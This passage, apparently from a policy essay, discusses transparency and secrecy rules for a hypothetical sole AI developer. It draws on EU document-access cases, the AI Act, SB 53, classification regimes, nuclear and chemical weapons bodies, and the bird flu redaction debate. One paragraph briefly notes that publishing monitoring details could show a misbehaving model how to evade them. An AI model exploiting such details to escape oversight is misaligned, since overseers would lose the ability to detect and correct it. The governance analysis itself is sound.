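The Commission also claimed that scrutinising a platform's compliance and understanding its risks are private interests, like a defendant's interest in preparing a defence. Yet earlier in the same inquiry it had acknowledged a "prominent public interest" behind the DSA's transparency rules. Anjinho replied that large platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which threaten society as a whole, not only the victims. People need information about these risks to decide whether to use a service, and countries need it to decide whether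 to change their laws. She added that transparency matters even more when a platform fails to give researchers the access it owes them.

The distinction between private and public interests does have a basis in case law. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner ByteDance, asked for 15 internal documents about the Commission's decision to place the company under the Digital Markets Act. In *Batchelor v Commission* (2026), the EU General Court held that other companies' interest in learning the Commission's reasons was private. But it called the interest in transparency and sound administration public, because that interest is objective and general. Millions of users' interest in knowing about a platform's dangers is at least as general, so the ruling does little to support the Commission's position against the journalist.

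Batchelor lost partly because he had argued only in general terms. According to the court, an applicant must show precisely how releasing the particular documents would serve the public interest. A journalist who wants an AI test report should therefore go beyond the general importance of AI safety and argue, for instance, that hospitals are about to install the model and could learn from the report whether the company has fixed a known fault.

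On 7 May 2026, one day after the *Novis* ruling, Anjinho closed the case with a finding of maladministration. Her finding came more than two and a half years after the request, and it did not bind the Commission or give the journalist any more of the report. The public had been able to read the redacted version since November 2024, but only because the DSA had required X to publish it. The Commission said that it had not contested X's redactions, and it never shared its assessment of them, so in effect the company under investigation decided what the public could read.

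The Commission's 2024 internal access rules, which are being challenged in court, set a general presumption against disclosing documents in DSA procedures. As the European Ombudsman noted, the General Court has already held that an institution's duties under the access regulation cannot depend on acts the institution itself adopts. The Commission will therefore need to justify the presumption on grounds other than its own rules.

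### The lie detector at the border

The X case was about whether officials had to examine a document at all. In *Breyer v REA*, officials had examined the documents, and the dispute was about how much they could withhold on grounds of commercial secrecy. The EU had funded iBorderCtrl, a three-year research project that began in 2016 and tested new border control technologies. One was meant to detect lies automatically from tiny movements in travellers' faces as they answered questions.

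In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the Research Executive Agency (REA), which had awarded the grant and held the project's documents, for access to them. The EU General Court's 2021 judgment in *Breyer v REA* lists the agency's answers for 15 documents produced during the project. One was already public, and the REA released parts of three and withheld the other eleven to protect the companies and institutes involved. It withheld technical designs and progress reports, but also the ethics adviser's first report, a legal and ethical review, and a paper on the risk of stigmatising people.

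The General Court annulled part of the refusal because the REA had overlooked Breyer's request for documents about the project's authorisation and had withheld too much of the material produced during the project. According to EU Reporter, the REA had to release legal and ethical evaluations of technologies such as automated lie detection where they did not relate specifically to iBorderCtrl. The court allowed it to keep evaluations of the project's own tools secret.

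Breyer appealed. He no longer disputed that the remaining passages were commercially sensitive but argued that an overriding public interest required their release. He said that the public had paid for the project, that journalists and scientists wanted to check whether the technology worked, and that the technology could affect fundamental rights. According to EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, the General Court had recognised a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology but had decided that existing arrangements satisfied it. The project had to publicise its results, and EU institutions and member states could ask for further information.

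In September 2023 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, although it found two errors in the lower court's reasoning. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, describes both. The lower court had treated the authorities' right to information as a substitute for public access, but authorities must keep what they receive confidential. It had also pointed out that the project's participants had a legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that such a duty does not prove compliance, so it cannot justify refusing documents that people need to verify compliance. Neither error changed the result, because the lower court's other reasons were enough to support it. The Court also held that public funding can create a genuine interest in access but is too general a reason to prevail alone.

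Breyer published the documents he had obtained and presented the case as a success. In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he concludes that only a project's tools and technologies can be trade secrets, that its results are not automatically secret, and that the public can request documents while research is still under way. He also says the released passages show that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal. These are the claimant's own readings, but they show why the legal and ethical reviews were worth suing for, even without the technical designs.

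For a sole developer, the ruling's point about legal duties is the most useful. If the developer says that its charter requires it to test every model, a journalist can answer that she wants to see whether it did so. This argument helps her only against exceptions that allow balancing. The distinction between general and project-specific evaluations is less helpful, because a safety case consists almost entirely of claims about one system. A court that made the same distinction might release the explanation of what a safety case is but withhold the evidence that the model is safe.

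### What AI companies must disclose

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting one of the most capable models on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company found and its safeguards. It must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and oversee other models.

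The public sees much less of these reports than the authorities do. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, and to safeguard investigations and public and national security. An outsider who wants a full report must still request it under the ordinary right of access to documents.

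Anjinho's best argument in the X case was that the law required the company to publish its report. A journalist who asked for a Model Report could not make that argument, because the AI Act does not require publication and the Code calls only for a summary. The Commission's case for a general presumption would therefore be stronger.

It would be even stronger once the Commission had opened proceedings against a company. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how such proceedings work. They formally open and close, and only the accused company has a right to see the file, after it has received the preliminary findings. The Commission may give the unredacted documents to a few of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must keep them secret. The General Court relied on closely similar features in *Novis*.

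When the Commission evaluates a model, the same regulation lets it demand the source code, the model weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. It may also order the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Any report the evaluators write for the Commission would be a document in the Commission's possession, so the journalist in Lisbon could request it. The report would be an outside assessment and not just the company's own account, though the Commission would probably refuse to release most of it.

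The Commission can require companies to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version of each document and briefly describe what they removed. If a company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose a business secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object. These rules serve the proceedings and give the public no new rights, but they leave the Commission with redacted versions that it could release to a journalist with little extra work.

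California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires more openness about redactions. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. Readers therefore learn roughly what is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company had a good reason to remove it. X also had to justify its redactions, but it sent its reasons to the Commission.

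California law gives less access than EU law to documents that companies send to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, so a journalist cannot argue that the public interest should prevail. EU law allows her to make that argument, though *Breyer* and the X case suggest that she would often lose or wait years. From 2027 California will publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised, aggregated information.

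### Models that companies use internally

Outsiders rely most on documents when a company is using a model internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use companies should disclose or make public. A company could comply by describing its internal use in very general terms. Under the Code, a company may also use a model internally for months before the Model Report is due.

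Charnock and colleagues count any model that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, training or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. They propose that companies report on what these models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards are in place and who governs their use. If a company can answer only a few questions, they would start with these four:

- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
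- How do its internal models differ in ability from those it has released?
- Which safeguards does it use?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted reviewers would receive the sensitive details. They argue that information about how a company trains a model to behave well would generally be safe to publish, but that a precise description of the monitoring system could show a thief or a misbehaving model how to evade it. Companies already publish some of this material. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company.

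One concern is that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal AI research, its rivals might speed up too. This concern would largely disappear if there were only one developer, but that developer could still be embarrassed by what it disclosed. Charnock and colleagues warn that a duty to publish unfavourable findings could discourage developers from looking for them.

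They also concede that a written report is hard to verify without access to the model and the systems around it, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because public statements create a record that others can later use against them. This seems too optimistic. The record is most useful to someone who can compare it with the company's reports to the regulator, which the public cannot obtain in California. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is very little for a leading AI company.

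Private evaluators have begun to examine some companies' internal models, which provides a partial check. But all these arrangements are designed for cases where one organisation builds the model and another, with no stake in it, receives the report. Under Forethought's plan, a contractor would report to the organisation that commissioned and would own the model. If the report was alarming, that organisation would have its own reasons to keep it secret, even if the contractor had no objection to releasing it.

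## Classification and the international bodies that use it

The Commission decided to withhold X's risk report only after a journalist had asked for it. Classification, by contrast, restricts access before anyone makes a request. An official marks information as secret when writing it down, and from then on only authorised people may see it. Anyone who copies a secret passage into a new report has to carry the marking over.

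Classification also restricts insiders. Suppose the sole developer classifies the report on its model's hacking ability. A safety researcher in the same building would need a security clearance, which requires vetting, and a reason to read that particular report. Limiting readers reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might spot a mistake in the tests or object to what the managers did next.

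### The EU's four levels

The Council's security rules, which date from 2013, set four levels according to the damage that unauthorised disclosure could do.

| Level | Possible effect of disclosure |
|---|---|
| TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to the essential interests of the EU or a member state |
| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Serious harm to those interests |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to those interests |
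| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | A disadvantage to the interests of the EU or a member state |

Readers at every level must need the information for their work, and at the top three levels they also need a clearance. The body that produces a document chooses its level by judging what harm disclosure could cause. It does not have to convince anyone outside, as an institution must when a court applies the harm test to its refusal of a request.

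An institution cannot refuse access to a document just because it carries a classification marking. If a journalist asks for a RESTREINT document, the institution still has to show that one of the ordinary exceptions applies. Article 9 of Regulation 1049/2001 adds a special procedure for "sensitive documents", which are those classified at the top three levels to protect security, defence or another interest covered by the absolute exceptions. Only officials with the right to read the document may handle the request, and they must word any refusal so that it does not reveal the secret.

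### One supplier's veto

Article 9 also requires the originator's consent before an institution releases a sensitive document or even lists it in the public register, a rule known as originator control. Intelligence services insist on such rules because a government that shares a secret wants to be sure the recipient will not pass it on.

The rule can even keep secret which states supplied the information. José Maria Sison, the Filipino communist leader whose assets the Council froze, wanted reports marked CONFIDENTIEL UE, and the states that had supplied the information refused to let the Council name them. Under the rules in force before 2001, an institution had to tell an applicant who had written a document so that he could ask the author for it. Sison wanted the states' names for the same purpose. He argued that without them he would have to start proceedings in every member state that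 might hold the documents.

The Court of Justice ruled against him on this point too. It held that an originator may keep secret a document's content, its existence and, if the existence becomes known anyway, the originator's own identity. The states' objection was sufficient, so the Council did not have to assess their reasons or explain what harm releasing the names would do. The judges accepted that this could make it practically impossible for an applicant to learn which state to ask, but did not consider this disproportionate for such sensitive material.

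Under a similar rule, one member could stop the whole AI developer from releasing information. Suppose Dutch intelligence tells the developer about an unrepaired weakness in the control systems of power stations. The testers check whether the model can find the weakness unaided, and they report that it can. Even if the other eight founders, including the United States, vote to publish, the Netherlands can keep that passage of the report secret without saying why. The developer could release the rest, but the report would lack its most important finding.

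Managers could also abuse the rule by inviting a friendly government to contribute a classified paragraph to an embarrassing report they wanted to keep secret. The developer could limit this danger by requiring suppliers to provide a publishable version along with the secret one. American intelligence agencies sometimes do something similar with a "tear line". The text below the line leaves out sources and methods so that the recipient can share it more widely.

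### The regulation proposed in 2022

EU institutions have separate security rules. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to give them common rules. Its aim, according to the European Parliament's summary, is a common high level of security for both classified and unclassified information. The opening articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, cover all the Union's institutions and bodies and divide unclassified information into three levels: public use, normal and sensitive. Every body would also have to name a Security Authority and manage its own risks, according to BILL's legislative tracker entry *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*.

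The regulation is still not law. BILL listed it at first reading in the Parliament in June 2026, and the Council was still drafting its own version in the autumn. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a file of working papers, includes five successive papers on one new article about managing classified meetings. The latest, dated 21 October, was prepared for a meeting of the Council's security committee on 5 November. The rules would not apply until two years after adoption.

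The Council is also replacing its 2013 security rules. It circulated a final consolidated text, the *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (Council of the European Union, 2025), in November 2025 and released it to the public in February 2026 with passages deleted. By October 2026 officials were drafting a declaration to go into the minutes with the new decision.

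Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, asked the Council for its 2026 working documents on the proposed regulation. The Council withheld one paper from Romania, saying its release would harm ongoing decision-making. He replied that a member state may ask the Council to withhold its document but has no veto, and that nobody had shown any specific harm. He also noted that the Council had released the other documents, which came from the same negotiations.

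This argument was sound for an ordinary document. In *Sweden v Commission* (December 2007), the EU's highest court held that a member state objecting to release must base its objection on one of the regulation's exceptions and give reasons. If the Romanian paper had been a sensitive document under Article 9, Romania's refusal would have been enough to block its release. A government that contributes to an AI test report therefore gains a great deal of control by getting its contribution classified at CONFIDENTIEL or above.

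### Bodies that guard other people's secrets

Some international organisations hold secrets mainly because states entrust them with information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors learn how much material a country has, where it is kept and how its nuclear plants work. A thief could use some of this information, and a commercial rival could use more of it.

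The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The model safeguards agreement, which the agency has used since the early 1970s for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, is stricter. Under it, the agency may not pass on what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its board of governors and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors only if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A state can keep its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, where inspectors come to read them.

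The IAEA publishes its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Each year it releases a statement on whether it found signs that countries had diverted nuclear material, while the detailed report goes to member states. Its reports to the board about particular countries are also restricted, though journalists often obtain them within hours.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. The treaty that created it includes an annex on confidentiality. A member state can designate the information it supplies as confidential, and the Director-General must also protect information whose disclosure could damage a state or the treaty's operation. The organisation may release information about a country with that country's express consent. It may also publish general information about how the treaty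 is working, under rules that its members approve.

OPCW members see more than the public does, since the annex entitles them to the declarations and general inspection results they need to judge whether others are complying. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If someone leaks information, the Director-General investigates and can waive their immunity so that a national court can try the case. A special commission settles disputes in which a state accuses the organisation of a breach of confidentiality, but citizens cannot use it to complain that the OPCW has disclosed too little.

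Confidentiality rules that protect states can also conceal disagreements among staff. An official OPCW investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, suggested that two gas cylinders found there had fallen from the air. An internal engineering assessment that leaked in 2019 cast doubt on this. In February 2020 an inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General stood by the official report, and in 2023 another OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The dissenters were probably wrong, but the public could compare their reasoning with the official account only because someone had leaked the assessment in breach of the rules.

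### Does confidentiality make states share more?

Defenders of these rules usually argue that states would otherwise tell the organisations much less. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson tested this in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article about intelligence and the IAEA. A government that has discovered another country's secret nuclear plant may want to expose it, but publishing a photograph or an intercepted call could reveal how the government got the evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation can solve this problem if it can receive, analyse and act on the evidence without spreading it.

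In February 1993, the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency had begun to strengthen its handling of intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a large Iraqi weapons programme they had missed.

Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and analysed all known nuclear proliferation cases. They found that once the IAEA could protect intelligence better, governments shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes tribunals, trade disputes and foreign investment, using further statistics, archives and interviews.

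The theory is convincing and the findings fit it, but the nuclear evidence cannot isolate the effect of confidentiality. The IAEA's reforms came just after the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which gave governments other reasons to share. Secret disclosures are also hard to count, because researchers can include only those that have since become public, and these may not be typical. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that a state that supplies intelligence selectively can influence which suspects the organisation pursues, and that other members may be unable to tell what that state has left out.

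For an AI developer, the research is mainly relevant to enforcing its monopoly. If a member's spies found an illegal training run in another country, that member would be more willing to report it to an organisation that could keep the source secret. Carnegie and Carson studied what states tell organisations about other states, so their results give no reason to expect that an organisation would work better if it concealed tests of its own model.

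### Bodies that produce their own secrets

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is a closer precedent. Six states founded it by treaty in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together, partly through joint research. Its founders expected this research to yield information with military value, so Articles 24 to 27 of the treaty deal with secrets that the organisation itself produces.

Article 24 covers information from Euratom's research programme whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of at least one member state. If the Commission thinks that disclosing a result could cause such harm, it gives the result a provisional security grading and informs the member states. They have three months to say whether they want to keep the grading, change it or declassify the result. The highest grading that any state has requested then applies. The Council can later lower or remove it,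 but only unanimously.

This procedure favours secrecy because one government can raise the grading against the wishes of all the others and then veto any reduction. If an AI developer founded by nine countries, including Japan, copied Article 24, Japan could keep a test report secret even if the other eight considered it harmless.

The other three articles mostly concern patents. A member state that tells Euratom about a nuclear patent application must say if the application needs a security grading and estimate how long the grading will be needed. Members that classify an invention may not prevent the inventor from applying for a patent in other member states, which must keep the application secret. An application outside the Community requires the consent of all members, but six months of silence counts as consent.

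Under Article 27, an inventor who loses money because of secrecy can claim compensation under national law, and the state that asked for the secrecy has to pay. This gives a government a reason to think before it asks. An AI treaty could adapt the idea by charging a member for keeping a document secret beyond a fixed date, although the people harmed by a secret test report would be much harder to identify than an inventor with a patent application.

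CERN took the opposite course. Under its 1953 convention, the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, because a laboratory that does no military work has few results to hide, and a government would struggle to run a weapons programme in one that must publish its findings.

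The duty to publish covers scientific results, so a journalist could not necessarily use it to obtain the minutes of a management meeting. For AI, the duty would go too far, because training methods are the results of experimental work and a "CERN for AI" that kept this clause would have to publish its algorithmic secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues avoid this problem in their European blueprint by moving sensitive programmes into a higher security tier. A ban on military work would also be hard to apply, since a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems can be used to repair or attack them.

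### Who would check the developer's classifiers?

Governments would give a sole developer intelligence about illegal training runs and weaknesses in their infrastructure, and it would need rules like the IAEA's for this material. But its most important secrets would be the model weights, training methods and test results, which it would produce itself or through contractors.

The developer would be the originator of those secrets, so it could release them without asking a supplier. It would also have a stronger motive to misuse classification. An IAEA inspector who protects the layout of a Brazilian enrichment plant is keeping somebody else's secret, and disclosing it would seldom embarrass the agency. When the developer's managers classify a report showing that they ignored a warning, they protect themselves, even if the report also contains passages that would help an attacker.

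Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could use its majority to set the developer's classification policy. Article 24 of the Euratom Treaty would instead let any founder demand secrecy. Neither rule would help the journalist, who needs someone with no share in the project to be able to challenge a classification marking.

American experience suggests that she would often have good grounds for a challenge. Over-classification means marking information as secret when disclosing it would do no real harm, or marking it at a higher level than the harm justifies. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated at a congressional hearing that about half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have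 been secret.

These are the impressions of experienced insiders, not counts from a random sample. When an American agency refuses to declassify a document, people can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. In most of the cases it has decided, the panel has released at least part of what the agency wanted to keep secret. However, people tend to appeal over documents they think are harmless, so the panel's figures probably exaggerate the problem.

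A government can be confident, without good reason, that publishing a document would cause harm. In 1971 the United States government tried to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Erwin Griswold argued for the government in the Supreme Court that publication would endanger the country, but he wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of such a threat.

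Incentives explain much of this overclassification. An official who marks a document too low may cause a leak and lose her job, but officials are rarely penalized for marking one too high. The pressure would be greater at an AI developer, where staff would fear releasing a sentence that helped a thief steal the model. Overclassification also weakens security, because staff who see canteen menus and weapon designs under the same marking stop taking it seriously.

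American rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. They also allow staff with access to a document to challenge its classification. A developer could easily copy both rules, but the panel that hears appeals would be harder to reproduce. Its members come from different agencies, and the official who made the original decision does not judge the appeal alone. A single developer would have to bring in outsiders or create a unit independent of its managers.

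The developer would also need short time limits. The Council's secretariat has to review the classification of its own documents at least every five years, unless it set a declassification date at the start. Five years may be reasonable for a diplomatic report, but an AI developer would ideally have repaired the safeguards described in a test report long before then. A review after every repair, or at least every few months, would suit such reports better. The US Department of Energy keeps a public list of its nuclear declassification decisions since 1946, and a similar list would let outsiders see whether the developer's reviews ever led to a release.

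### Secret from the moment of creation

Information normally becomes classified when an official marks it, but American law makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, or about producing the nuclear material for them, is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. This "born secret" rule applies to private and university research as well as to the government's own.

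*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the United States could classify AI research in the same way. Mark and Scher consider this sound policy in principle, because anyone with enough computers could otherwise use a dangerous method published in a paper. But they foresee serious legal obstacles, the first being that no agency has the power to do it. American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise measures of such importance, and Mark and Scher do not think a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in an emergency.

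Free speech is the harder problem. A government ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case because it had not met the heavy burden of justifying one. Mark and Scher take from the case the standard that a ban is allowed only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The Papers were classified, so classification alone does not stop a newspaper from printing a secret it has obtained.

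Only one court has ruled directly on whether the born secret rule can override free speech. In 1979 a federal district court stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". The government dropped the case after a newspaper made similar information public by printing a letter. The Supreme Court never considered the matter, so the ruling binds no other court.

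The government could at least cite the known destructive power of a hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubted that a court would accept a speculative danger, even an existential one, as grounds for a ban. A ban on one paper that gave tested instructions for a biological weapon would be more likely to survive in court than a general ban on research into more efficient AI training.

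The constitutional protection also depends on the type of information. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The government could therefore restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of a method for producing better ones, although the method may be useful for longer. Academic research would probably have more protection than commercial research.

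Enforcement would be difficult too. Someone who learned how to build a hydrogen bomb would still need materials that are extremely hard to get, whereas AI researchers may need only rented computers. Mark and Scher see this as a reason for a strong classification scheme, but it is also a reason to doubt that one would work. They note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets.

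Scientific secrecy has sometimes succeeded without a law requiring it. In 1940 physicists in the United States, prompted by Leo Szilard, held back several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. Szilard had to persuade a small community of physicists, many of whom feared a German bomb, whereas AI researchers are far more numerous, work for rival companies and disagree about the danger.

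The sole developer could bind its own staff through contracts and clearances, so it would need a born secret rule only for outsiders. A graduate student who independently discovered one of the developer's training methods could help an illegal project by publishing it, and only national law could stop her. Lawmakers would have to define in public what she may not write about. "Methods that make AI cheaper to train" would cover a large part of computer science, but the developer's rivals might learn from a narrower definition where to look.

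Copying the American nuclear rules could also obstruct the international project. The 1946 Act ended the close cooperation with Britain that had helped produce the atomic bomb, and the two countries did not fully restore it until 1958. With authorised exceptions, the 1954 version still barred exchanges of nuclear weapons data with other nations until effective international safeguards existed. If Congress passed the same restriction for AI, an American contractor would need special permission to show its test results to the other eight founders.

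## Which facts about an AI system are dangerous to publish

Somebody has to judge which facts would help someone do damage, whether a sole developer applies the EU's harm test or classifies documents in advance. The usual term for this problem, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

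### Methods, data, ideas and news

Some information is dangerous because it is specific. Bostrom calls this a data hazard and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop unaided, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes just revealing that something is possible is dangerous, because others learn that their efforts can succeed. Drawing attention to a known fact can also be dangerous, because it can help an attacker find the few good options among many.

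Bostrom has no separate category for usable methods, although many disputes about publication are over methods. For an AI developer, the model weights are data and the full recipe for training a model is a method. "Let the model work through a problem in steps before it answers" is an idea, and a headline about a model breaking into a bank is only news.

The idea behind an AI system, and the news that it works, can spread quickly even when the details are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, with its weights and a description of its method. DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model, so the effect of OpenAI's announcement is uncertain, but the secrecy gained OpenAI little time.

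Concealment can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing their fission research, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. In 2011, American officials had to do that quickly for two papers about bird flu.

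### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often study flu in ferrets because it affects them in some of the same ways it affects people. About 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely infected people and hardly ever passed between them. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

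Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result using a less virulent strain. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. The board had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the mutations and the experimental details that would let someone repeat the work. The board's members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian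 Influenza* (2013). They thought the basic result worth publishing because nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, and health authorities could now prepare for that possibility.

Health laboratories wanted the details too, so that they could watch for the same mutations in nature. The government therefore promised to find a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the two journals would accept redaction only if such a system existed. In January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

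The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva in February, including both lead researchers, journal editors and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was not workable. Nobody had a system for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential, and building one would take too long. Some participants added that the methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. From a public health perspective, the group preferred full publication after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

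CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute that had funded the studies. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that society should decide how much safety was enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race". The same objection would apply if a sole developer's own scientists decided what the developer could publish.

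The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that both caused severe disease and spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near future. They also feared that withholding useful information would damage international cooperation against flu. The minority believed Fouchier's paper described such a virus, and doubted that health services could soon use the data. The US health secretary accepted the majority's advice, and the journals published the papers in May and June.

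Some of the board's members later gave another reason for the reversal. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) write in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* that the board learned that redaction was not feasible, partly because of export controls, and that the journals had to publish everything or nothing. Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system and no agency was willing to run one.

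American export law made selective sharing harder than publication. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, scientists could publish a paper without a licence but needed one to share unpublished details with selected colleagues abroad, even in conversation. A 1985 presidential directive had left researchers to choose between open publication and classification, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes classification as impractical for work already done in an unclassified laboratory.

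The board also heard a classified briefing and considered unpublished data on the virus, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether new evidence or the lack of a sharing system did more to change its mind.

The following year, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did publish a finding without its dangerous details. Researchers believed they had discovered a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and at their request the journal published two papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision and expected the secrecy to last only until someone developed an antitoxin, but they asked how other scientists would confirm the work. The question mattered because US government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin.

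Other editors were unconvinced. *Nature* decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, asked who would hold the missing data, who would choose the readers, and how a university could keep the data confidential. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) quotes him as saying that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had needed a special risk assessment and that the journal had rejected none of them because of the risk.

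Redaction suited the toxin better than the bird flu papers because doctors could use the news that the toxin existed without knowing its sequence. In the bird flu papers, the mutations an attacker would want were also the ones health laboratories would look for, and removing the methods would have hidden little because they were ordinary. An AI developer could face both situations. If an unusual trick brought out its model's hacking ability, removing the trick from the test report would give a good deal of protection. If the testers had only given the model standard tools and more time, an expert could work out nearly everything from the result alone. In either case, the developer would need a working system for sharing details with trusted outsiders before it had any to share.

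### What an AI developer knows

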